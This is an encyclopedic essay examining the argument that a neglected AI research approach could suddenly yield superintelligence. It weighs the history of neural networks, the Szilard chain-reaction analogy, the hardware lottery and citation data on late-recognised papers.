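# The argument from neglected research approaches in AI risk

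## How neural networks were sidelined and came back

The argument from neglected research approaches concerns where very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might come from. An approach is a family of methods for building AI that share a core idea. Neural networks, the approach behind today's best systems, spent long periods out of favour with much of the AI field. From this, proponents of the argument reason that another approach that few people now fund or take seriously could also turn out to work, perhaps suddenly and through the work of a small group. Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

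The argument leans heavily on this one piece of history, so it matters how little support neural networks really had, and for how long.

### Two ways to build an intelligent machine

A neural network consists of many simple, connected processing units that roughly imitate brain cells. Each connection has a weight, which is a number. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and passes on an output that depends on the total.

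The units usually form layers. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) gives the example of a network that detects whether a photograph contains a hot dog. For a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, the first layer has 10,000 units, one for the brightness of each pixel. These connect to a second layer of a few thousand units, and so on up to a final layer of two, for "hot dog" and "not hot dog". If the second layer has 2,000 units, there are already 20 million weights to set between the first two layers.

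A neural network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The computer runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. It usually calculates these contributions by backpropagation, which starts at the last layer, where the error can be measured directly, and works back one layer at a time. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with the next photograph, millions of times. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

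Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training a neural network, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, mostly by predicting the next word or piece of a word.

In symbolic AI, by contrast, programmers write down facts and rules, and the program applies logic to them. The best-known attempt to do this for common sense is Cyc, which the researcher Douglas Lenat began in 1984. By 2017 it held 24.5 million rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and it was still far from general intelligence. Symbolic AI and neural network researchers did not much like each other and competed for the same funding for decades.

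### The perceptron and its critics

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built the pioneering neural network, the perceptron, with funding from the US Navy. Its 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 units and a single output. Small motors adjusted the weights by turning electrical dials up and down. Smithsonian Magazine describes how a researcher taught it to sort faces, flipping a switch to "wrong" when it classified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. In 1958 the *New York Times* quoted Rosenblatt as saying that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does.

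In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The simplest example is "exclusive or", which requires answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. A single unit answers 1 only when the weighted total of its inputs exceeds some threshold t. It has to answer 0 when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It has to answer 1 when either input is on alone, so each of the two weights must be larger than t. The two weights together then exceed 2t, which is at least t, so any unit that meets these conditions wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are on.

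A network with an extra layer can compute exclusive-or. One unit detects "at least one input is on", a second detects "both are on", and a third answers 1 when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers in the 1960s knew this, as Olazaran (1991) recounts in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based on interviews with many of the participants, but they lacked an adequate procedure for finding the weights of a multilayer network. Minsky and Papert offered no proof on that question. They gave an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to multilayer networks] is sterile" and added that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

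According to Olazaran, two of the three main American groups had left neural networks before the book came out, which doesn't fit very well with the popular account that the book caused nearly everyone to give up. MIT Technology Review gives more or less that account. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding for its neural network machine in 1966 and took up robotics within symbolic AI. Only Rosenblatt was still working on neural networks, with a perceptron called Tobermory that was supposed to see, hear and speak, and he too had failed to win large grants well before 1969. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

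The Pentagon's research agency, first called ARPA and later DARPA, had already chosen to fund symbolic AI. According to a report that Olazaran cites, the agency supplied about 75% of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974. Because there were so few sponsors, its preference nearly determined which approach was funded nationwide.

In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) disputes the standard story that the proofs showed neural networks could make no further progress and had to be abandoned. He argues that this reading resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own channels of funding and authority. The researchers closest to the problem could interpret the evidence in more than one way. Olazaran takes the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s, and the subsequent rewriting of the official history,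 as further signs of this.

Olazaran's emphasis on institutions calls for some caution, because he works in a school of sociology that declines on principle to explain the end of a scientific dispute by the technical merits of the winning side. People who were in the field give simpler reasons. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, wrote that symbolic programs improved so fast in the 1960s that they outclassed the networks, which also needed more computing power than anyone had. Minsky was hardly neutral, but Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI in those years, also gave a technical explanation. He told Wenz (2017), in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, that the main reason was that no one could work out how to train networks with several layers.

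These accounts can both be right. The obstacle was real, and the verdict that it was permanent went well beyond what anyone had proved.

### Revival and second decline

A few people carried on with neural networks through the 1970s, mostly as individuals. In 1974 Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, described a method close to backpropagation, one of the pieces the field was missing. According to Olazaran, he met considerable resistance to the idea of applying it to neural networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams with popularizing backpropagation, though they were not the first to find the basic idea.

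Enthusiasm came back very quickly. Olazaran's figures give an idea of the scale:

- The first big neural network conference, in San Diego in 1987, drew 1,500 people. The following year's drew 2,200.
- A new International Neural Network Society had 3,500 members by 1989.
- DARPA approved a 28-month programme worth $33 million, after its own study had led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years.
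- By the end of 1990 there were some 300 vendors of neural network products worldwide.

By 1989, most of the big American funding agencies had neural network programmes, as did the European Community and several European governments. The approach was therefore not sidelined for the whole period from 1969 to 2012.

The boom didn't last. Neural networks could now learn, but for most purposes not well enough to beat the alternatives. Symbolic AI was in trouble too, since the market for expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules) had collapsed. According to IEEE Spectrum, neither approach was academically fashionable by the 1990s, because both seemed to have failed.

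### How marginal the field was

Researchers who kept working on neural networks remember their ideas being dismissed. BarrieToday, a Canadian news site, reported in October 2024, when Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, that he recalled sceptics who were "very confident that these things were just a waste of time". In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's leading figures, said opinion took about two decades to shift, and remembered Hinton's frustration at having his ideas rejected. Onstad's 2018 profile, *Mr. Robot*, describes Hinton as being at the edges of AI research for more than 30 years. In January 2026, the *Financial Times* called neural networks "practically a dead field" in the 1980s, when the French computer scientist Yann LeCun was a student (quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, 2026).

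Nearly all of this account comes from the winners' recollections in profiles and prize coverage, and such stories tend to begin with hardship. In the comments on Language Log, a linguistics blog, one reader called the "dead field" line an exaggeration. Another said the subject can't have been very taboo if Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, hired LeCun to work on it.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a largely public funder, had supported Hinton since 1987. In 2004, according to Sandusky (2024) in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded it to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About 15 people made the pitch at a hotel in Vancouver, at a time when most computer scientists thought the idea was crazy. CIFAR gave them roughly $10 million over ten years. This came to about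 $1 million a year, spread over several universities, compared with some $14 million a year for the DARPA programme of 1989. The group's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

The budget was tiny, but CIFAR was not the only funder, contrary to the popular story. Sandusky, writing for CIFAR itself, mentions that Canada's national science funding council also paid for Hinton's work after he moved to Toronto. In 1992 Hinton was defending neural networks in *Scientific American*, which suggests he was not an outcast.

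Industry, meanwhile, was using neural networks. LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988, where he and Bengio applied them to reading printed and handwritten characters. American banks, which are conservative businesses, soon adopted the technique for processing checks, around two decades before neural networks supposedly proved themselves.

*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a French study of the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks, found that proponents of symbolic AI long "mocked and ostracized" neural networks. It also found that neural networks were clearly dominant again in the scientific literature from the mid-1990s, just when they were supposedly going out of fashion.

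Cardon and colleagues plotted the ratio of cited neural network papers to cited symbolic ones, which would rise when work on expert systems collapsed even if work on neural networks did not grow. Their search also included any paper in a very large database that used terms such as "artificial neural network", so a paper by an engineer who used a small network to model a chemical plant would count. The numbers are good evidence that people went on using and writing about neural networks, but little evidence of whether a young researcher could get a job in a computer science department by proposing to build intelligent machines out of them.

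Neural networks probably went through two low periods, the first much deeper than the second. From the late 1960s to the early 1980s, the approach had little money and almost no standing within AI. From the mid-1990s until about 2010, it had lost its prestige and most of its sponsors, but it still had trained researchers, a literature, customers and a method that worked. The approach was known in both periods, but "sidelined" is a fair word for them if it means only that an approach gets little money, talent or attention, whether or not it deserves more.

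### 2012 and after

Neural networks came back one field at a time. Cardon and colleagues list speech among the areas that neural networks upended from 2010 onwards, but the best-known result is in image recognition. ImageNet was a yearly competition in which research groups wrote programs to sort more than a million photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Hinton entered it with two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their network, AlexNet, had 650,000 units in many layers (hence "deep learning"). Its error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

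A computer vision researcher who attended the conference where Krizhevsky presented the result described the scene to Cardon and colleagues. The room was packed, and the field's established figures were looking for reasons the method wouldn't carry over to other tasks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun was delighted to say they were exactly the same.

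He was simplifying only slightly. The timing of the comeback depended mostly on hardware and data. Graphics chips made for video games provided cheap computation, and the web provided more pictures and text than anyone had had before.

The rest of the field quickly switched to neural networks. Almost everyone used them in the next year's competition, and by 2017 many entrants had error rates around 5% and the organizers closed the contest. The deep learning revolution was far from over, though MIT Technology Review wondered that year whether it was nearer its end than its beginning, since it all rested on one idea from the 1980s, backpropagation. As of December 2026, neural networks underlie every leading AI system, most of which are LLMs or systems built around one, and developers still train them with backpropagation.

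## The argument and its three versions

The argument usually turns up in fragments, such as a remark about how few people once believed in neural networks, followed by a warning about AI in general. Put together, the steps are:

1. For long periods, most AI experts dismissed neural networks as a way to build intelligent machines.
2. Those experts were wrong, since neural networks became the basis of the most capable AI systems.
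3. Expert dismissal is therefore weak evidence that an approach will fail.
4. There are other approaches that experts dismiss or ignore today.
5. One of them could therefore yield powerful AI, meaning AGI or even superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field).
6. It could do so suddenly, with little time between looking unimportant and being powerful.

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this.

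The modest version is only that nobody can rule out powerful AI arriving by an unexpected route. It needs premises 1 to 5, with "could" in its weakest sense, and it doesn't need suddenness. It would probably work without the history of neural networks, because nobody has shown that LLMs are the only route to AGI.

The strong version is that a far better approach probably exists outside the mainstream. None of the six premises establishes this. Experts' mistakes about neural networks can show that a dismissed approach might work, but showing that a far better one probably exists requires other evidence.

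The strategic version adds that a small group could build such an AI unnoticed. It depends on nearly everything in the strong version, because a new approach that was only slightly better would leave the incumbents (the few companies that lead the field and hold most of its compute) with their advantage. It also requires premise 6, since slow progress would give others time to notice and copy the work. The seventh premise, which it adds, is that a small group can gather enough money, compute and skill to finish the job before anyone recognizes what it has.

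### Who uses the neural network example, and for what

The modest version is the most common. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that other approaches may reach superintelligence soon even if LLMs don't. Their precedent is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, they write that "a handful of people at Google" developed it and that the next breakthrough of that size might or might not take AI past a critical threshold. They do not know how many breakthroughs remain, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions one and five as possibilities.

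The transformer was a simple idea with large effects, but it did not come from a neglected approach. Researchers at one of the richest companies in the world developed it as an advance within neural networks, which had already been dominant for years.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, defended the modest version in 2023 in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He argued that AI had changed enormously in the previous 10 or 20 years, so another 10 or 20 would be enough for techniques that were underdeveloped or did not exist yet to mature. He did not say there which technique it would be.

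Byrnes has since become the main defender of the strong version, and he accepts most of the strategic one. In a 2025 essay he predicted that a small group working on a new approach would produce superintelligence with very little compute and almost no warning. He expects the crucial work to appear in public, as papers and code about toy models that hardly anyone takes seriously.

His main reason is that the human brain shows that a much better learning method is possible. His examples of inventions that could have come many years earlier are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He doesn't base the argument on the history of neural networks. Deep learning comes up later, in a passage on timing, where he shows how fast a field can move by noting that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012.

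Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, does count deep learning among his precedents. His *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, answers people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new approach. Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to LLMs, including deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017, and uses the time since each as a rough guide to how long another advance of that size might take. He focuses on how often such advances come and doesn't discuss how badly experts judged the earlier ones.

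He also expects the leading labs to benefit. He thinks they already have untried proposals for new approaches, and that if LLMs stopped improving, they would try these and put their existing compute into the one that worked. Alexander therefore accepts the modest version and gives a reason to doubt the strategic one.

Ilya Sutskever's use of the neural network example comes closest to supporting the case for a small group. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked computers large enough to demonstrate them convincingly. He thinks computing power is no longer the main obstacle. AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he said were equivalent to about two of today's.

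Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that more compute helps in building the best system. But his claim was about proving an idea, which comes long before overtaking the incumbents. His own company had raised $3 billion, so it is small only compared with its rivals.

None of these writers bases the case on premise 3, that expert dismissal is weak evidence. They use the history for other purposes, or cite different history. Premise 3, which makes the argument distinctive, therefore has the least developed defence.

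### How much follows from the experts' mistake

The first two premises are roughly true, though neural networks never lost all their support. Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview with Yascha Mounk that "almost everybody" in the last century tried to base AI on logic. He added that this approach could have worked but did not work very well.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) attributes the delay partly to unsuitable hardware. If so, an expert who was sceptical of neural networks in 1975 was right about every network that anyone could build at the time and wrong only about future ones.

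There was also a more technical mistake. According to the same work, the accepted view for decades was that networks with many layers were too hard to train. One worry was that the training signal could fade or blow up, because backpropagation multiplies one factor after another as it works back through the layers. If each factor is 0.5, the signal after 20 layers is about a millionth of its original size. The other was that training could get stuck at a "local minimum", a setting of the weights where every small change makes the error worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Both worries were reasonable, but neither made deep networks untrainable. This helps the argument more than the hardware story does, because here the experts had a specific reason for pessimism and that reason turned out to be wrong.

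*Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) offers a dissenting view of premise 2, claiming that other methods, "far out of today's spotlight", could have delivered the same jump in accuracy that made AlexNet famous in 2012, with much less computation. If so, neural networks were not the only good approach that people overlooked, and others may be overlooked now. But neural networks mattered because they kept improving for more than a decade afterwards, on language as well as images, and a method that equals AlexNet at classifying photographs may not do that.

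Even if the experts made a serious mistake, we can't tell from one mistake how often they make them, and that rate affects how likely a dismissed approach is to work. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 possible approaches, of which 100 would work if people pursued them properly, and that experts dismiss 90% of the 900 that would fail. If they also dismiss half of the good ones, they reject 810 bad approaches and 50 good ones, so about 6% of the dismissed approaches would work. If they dismiss only a tenth of the good ones, the figure is about 1%. Both figures are lower than the 10% of all approaches that would work, so dismissal is evidence against an approach even if experts reject half of the good ones.

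The neural network case shows that experts sometimes dismiss a good approach, but not how often they do so.

Premise 5 is that at least one of the dismissed approaches could work, which is easier to defend than a claim about any particular one. If each of n approaches has a chance p of working, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 dismissed approaches, this is about 70% with the bad experts and 22% with the better ones. The chances are not actually independent, since several approaches may fail for the same reason, and "working" in this example falls far short of producing AGI. Still, the calculation shows how someone can doubt each unpopular approach and take the argument seriously.

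### Which approaches are left?

Premise 4 is that dismissed approaches exist today. This is surely true of some approaches, but the best-known alternatives are not very obscure, and most keep much of the current approach. Scientific American reports growing interest in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Many researchers welcome it as an escape from what they consider an "unhealthy monopoly" of neural networks, and some hope that a better combination could lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, who has left Meta to launch a start-up, discussed the limits of LLMs in a *Financial Times* interview quoted by Language Log, and few dismissed researchers get that kind of attention.

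Alexander pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back one must go to find the common ancestor of LLMs and the first AGI. LeCun, as Alexander reads him, would go back to deep learning and take a different branch from there. Gary Marcus, another well-known critic of LLMs, would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks of some kind, because the human brain is one.

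If that is right, a surprise is most likely to come from a neglected branch of neural network research. Such a surprise might still matter a great deal, but it would be less like the original story, in which one family of methods displaced another. It would also suit the incumbents, who already have the hardware and staff for neural networks.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) goes further against premise 5. It reports no known alternative, mature "or indeed nascent", that comes near to competing with the present approach. This is some evidence against the premise, because DeepMind has strong reasons to look for alternatives. But judging approaches by whether they are already close to competitive would probably have ruled out neural networks for much of their history. The paper also lists reasons why funding stays with the present approach: alternatives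 are riskier, they take longer to pay off, and switching could waste what developers have already invested in data centres and skilled staff. These reasons would deter funders from good alternatives as well as bad ones.

The history of neural networks is awkward for premise 6. MIT Technology Review counts 26 years between the 1986 work on backpropagation and AlexNet. Only the field's change of mind was sudden. A defender of the argument can reply that most of the delay was a wait for computing power that now exists, but the neural network case cannot establish this claim about the present.

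### Yudkowsky's bad example

Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people warning that a new breakthrough could make AI dangerous, but in 2008 he was making fun of neural networks. In a series of blog posts, he complained that people outside the field kept offering them as the brilliant new idea that would overthrow the establishment, though they were decades old and, like the established approaches, had not produced real AI.

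Yudkowsky's main target was the sales pitch that neural networks will succeed because symbolic AI has failed and neural networks are its opposite. He replied that you can't infer what will work from ten thousand failures. A computer stops when you unplug it, but that doesn't mean the ideal computer would have no processor and run without electricity. There are so many possible methods that the failure of one is hardly any evidence for its supposed opposite.

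This reasoning was logically sound, though it proved very wrong as a judgement about neural networks. The logic applies directly to the argument from neglected approaches, because believing that LLMs will fall short is not in itself a reason to favour any particular alternative.

People disagree about how badly Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks. Some of his readers say he was criticizing the marketing, or that his real worry was safety. A paper he published in the same year gives them some support, because it accepts that neural networks had grown in power over decades and objects that nobody can see how they reach their decisions. But he also told a commenter that he was "no fan of neurons", and wrote that a typical neural network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. It is hard to believe that he wrote this while expecting neural networks to succeed. He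 also thought symbolic AI would fail to produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon.

In 2023, he admitted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had not believed stacking more transformer layers would lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already past the point where he had expected the approach to stop. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. Transformers did not exist in 2008, so this was not quite a retraction of the old posts, and people still argue about how much he conceded.

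One of those posts also contains a better historical argument for hidden ideas than the usual story about dismissal. Yudkowsky saw backpropagation as a simple application of calculus. He wrote that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed it took a couple of hours, or three days at most, to get there from the perceptron. By his count it took 17 years, from 1957 to 1974. He was warning that the theory needed for safe AI might also take decades, but the example shows equally well that an idea can be simple in hindsight and still go unfound. The lesson would be more limited if, as a commenter suggested, the delay arose because AI researchers of that period did not learn or use much continuous mathematics, which backpropagation requires.

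### Who saw it coming?

Many others shared Yudkowsky's view, according to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who was early to argue that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. In 2023, Gwern recalled that neural networks had seemed extremely far from success to practically everyone in 2008. Gwern had thought the basic case for them was obviously correct, because humans think with neural networks, but was still unimpressed by the results. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who energetically promoted his laboratory's work, could point to little more than wins in handwritten digit recognition contests.

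According to Gwern, everyone was wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning except Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. His reasoning was about half extrapolation of growing computing power, which held up well, and half enthusiasm for new discoveries about the brain. Gwern says DeepMind has since abandoned most of the research those discoveries inspired.

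"Everyone" is too strong, because Hinton, LeCun and Bengio worked on neural networks throughout, and other people in the same online discussions say they had always expected the approach to succeed. Gwern gives some credit to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book forecast machines equivalent to humans in about 40 years, also based mainly on the growth of computing power. The account is also one person's memory of a fairly small circle, written long after the result was known.

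But if Gwern's account is broadly right, doubt about neural networks was then so common, even among people who accepted the basic case for them, that it was little help in telling good approaches from bad ones. That supports premise 3, but it is much less encouraging for anyone who claims to know which approach comes next. The best forecaster in the account was right partly for the wrong reasons, and we remember him because his approach won. Someone choosing among confident outsiders in 2008 would have needed a way to tell Legg from all the people who were equally confident about something else, and Gwern's account doesn't provide one.

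### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has used a similar argument from nuclear physics to warn against trusting experts who say that superhuman AI will not happen. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in the newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can release four, and after 80 steps there are about 10²⁴ neutrons.

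People often tell this story alongside the one about neural networks, but researchers had tried neural networks and lost interest in them, whereas nobody had yet thought of the chain reaction. The idea could hardly have come much sooner, because James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only in 1932, in Rutherford's laboratory. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released.

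The Szilard case therefore doesn't need premise 4. It supports the modest version directly by showing that an expert can be right about every existing method and still be wrong about the future, because someone may think of a new one. It gives no reason to go back to unpopular research programmes, whereas the neural network case does. A funder or a government can list sidelined approaches and follow them, but neither can list an idea that nobody has had yet.

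Byrnes includes the chain reaction among his examples with some hesitation. He concedes that it first required advances in physics, and suggests that AI may likewise require some understanding that is still missing.

People tell the second half of the story less often. Szilard tried to keep his idea secret and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty, but he did not know which element would work. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium, and within months teams in several countries were investigating a chain reaction. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea, as part of an enormous American government programme.

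## What counts as neglect, and how often neglected work pays off

People tend to describe both the nuclear chain reaction before Szilard and neural networks before AlexNet as neglected ideas. Only the neural network case is evidence about how well experts judge ideas, because experts had considered neural networks and rejected them.

An approach can end up with little support in at least four ways:

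- Nobody tries it, usually because nobody has had the idea.
- Researchers try it, run into a problem and give up, although they could have solved the problem with the tools they had.
- A few people keep working on it, but they have too little money, staff or computing power to show what it can do.
- It cannot work yet, because it needs hardware that does not exist.

When an approach needs hardware that does not exist, sceptics are right that it can't work yet. The approach is sidelined but not clearly neglected, since its funding may roughly match its near-term prospects. Support for premise 3 of the argument, that expert dismissal is weak evidence of failure, has to come from cases where researchers abandoned or underfunded an approach that would have worked at the time.

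### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery*, an essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020), gave the hardware problem its usual name. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer carries out calculations more or less in order, which suits programs that follow rules. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which splits into thousands of small calculations that can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are good at this because drawing a video game also takes many small calculations at once.

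It was a lottery in the sense that nobody designed the winning chips for neural networks. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, the software for running general programs on GPUs that later revived neural networks. According to Understanding AI, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking of jobs like weather simulation at the time. Investors disliked the project. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009.

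An approach described as unworkable is often only much too expensive. Computer Architecture Today contrasts two systems from 2012, Google's DistBelief, which trained neural networks on tens of thousands of CPU cores, and AlexNet, which needed two GPUs. The networks were different, so the comparison doesn't establish exactly how many CPU cores match one GPU. But it shows that a very rich company could train large networks without GPUs when a university group could not, so it is hard to separate approaches that lack hardware from those that lack money.

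Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse, because chipmakers now design chips for today's neural networks, which makes it harder to try anything else. One of her examples is the capsule network, a design that Hinton worked on. It relies on operations that run acceptably on CPUs but badly on chips built for multiplying grids of numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion may be in a similar position. A text diffusion model starts from noise and refines a whole passage at once, whereas most LLMs write one word or part of a word at a time. *Beyond Moore's Law* also acknowledges that researchers make faster progress when they concentrate on what current machines do well.

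Hooker recognizes that all such claims are hard to prove. Showing that an idea lost because of hardware requires knowing how it would have performed on hardware that nobody built. We know this for neural networks only because suitable hardware later became available. Supporters of almost any failed approach can blame the hardware, and it is hard to prove them wrong. Capsule networks, for example, might be a good idea that needs a different chip, or they might just be worse.

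### Which kind of neglect neural networks suffered

The answer depends on the decade.

From the late 1960s to 1986, neural network research mainly lacked backpropagation, which needed no new kind of computer, at least for small networks. Researchers seem to have given up too early, and this part of the history supports the argument most strongly.

After 1986 the problem was the size of the networks. In 1998 LeCun described a document-reading network with seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many, but otherwise differed little in design. Its two GPUs trained it hundreds of times faster than a CPU could have. A job that takes a week would take nearly four years on hardware 200 times slower.

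According to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a society for computing professionals, earlier image collections were also too small for a network like AlexNet, and computer vision researchers regarded some of them as toys. Caltech 101, for example, had 9,000 images, compared with 14 million in ImageNet.

Neural networks worked on small, simple images before AlexNet. At one point LeCun's system read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States. A reader of Understanding AI therefore went a bit too far in concluding that the conventional wisdom was right because AlexNet's components did not work until someone combined them.

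Someone also had to create the missing components. The data for ImageNet was missing partly because few people believed in collecting it and partly because the technology for labelling it was new. Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, met plenty of scepticism. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and the project nearly exhausted her laboratory's money. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label the images. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that had opened a couple of years earlier, cut this to two years.

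For recognizing images on ImageNet's scale, the avoidable delay was about three of the 26 years between 1986 and 2012, counting from ImageNet, or six, counting from CUDA. In 2004, researchers reported a nearly twentyfold speed-up from running a neural network on a GPU. CUDA followed in 2006, and ImageNet was ready in 2009. Support vector machines, a mathematically tidier method that many researchers then preferred, won the first two ImageNet competitions in 2010 and 2011 with only small improvements. Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network, in 2012.

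This weakens the argument quite a lot, because for most of those 26 years the sceptics were right about every computer they could buy. Premise 3 would be stronger as the claim that experts' dismissals are weak evidence about what will happen once computers are a thousand times cheaper. This narrower claim applies only to approaches that need cheaper computing.

### Measuring late recognition

Neural networks are one case, but it would help to know how common such cases are. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. Citations are a crude measure of neglect, but they exist for millions of papers and anyone can count them afterwards.

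Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a score for this called the beauty coefficient, B. On a graph of a paper's citations per year, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year in which citations peak. A paper whose citations grow steadily follows the line. One that hardly anyone notices until late stays well below it. For each year, they take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, divide it by that number (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results:

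B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max{1, c(t)}, with t running from 0 to m

Here c(t) is the number of citations the paper receives t years after publication, m is its age when citations peak, and ℓ(t) = c(0) + t·[c(m) − c(0)]/m is the height of the line. Dividing by c(t) makes early citations lower the score heavily.

Take a paper whose citations peak at 10 in its fifth year:

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
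|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that year, c(t) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Height of the line, ℓ(t) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gap divided by max{1, c(t)} | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to B = 13. If the paper had received no citations before the fifth year, B would be 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20. If its citations had risen by two every year, B would be 0.

If a paper has no citations until it peaks at c citations in year m, the formula reduces to c(m − 1)/2. A paper that went uncited for fifty years and then peaked at 100 citations in a single year would score 2,450, enough to rank among the 15 highest scores that Ke and colleagues found.

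They calculated B for 22,379,244 papers from Web of Science, a database covering most fields of research, and separately for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They concluded that sleeping beauties are "not exceptional". The scores form a continuous range from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no natural cutoff for calling a paper a sleeping beauty. Chance does not explain the high scores. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among the physics papers, without letting any paper be cited before it was published, the highest B was 30, whereas one real paper scored 1,722.

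Earlier work suggested that sleeping beauties were much rarer. According to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, Anthony van Raan, who coined the term in 2004, found that about 0.01% of the papers published in a given year qualified. The disagreement is mostly about where to draw the line. Van Raan had to choose how long a paper must go with few citations, how few those must be, and how many it must receive afterwards. His later study of physics, chemistry and engineering, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), describes a continuous range from mild to extreme cases.

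In the Web of Science data, a paper needs a B of at least 33.21 to be in the top 1%. A paper with no citations for ten years and then eight in one year qualifies, with a B of 36 by the formula above. That is late recognition, but on a much smaller scale than that of neural networks. The top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000, have a B of at least 317.93.

The argument from neglected approaches depends on a different number, the chance that work people now ignore will later turn out to matter. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years becomes a sleeping beauty. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that a paper with no citations after ten years would probably never get one.

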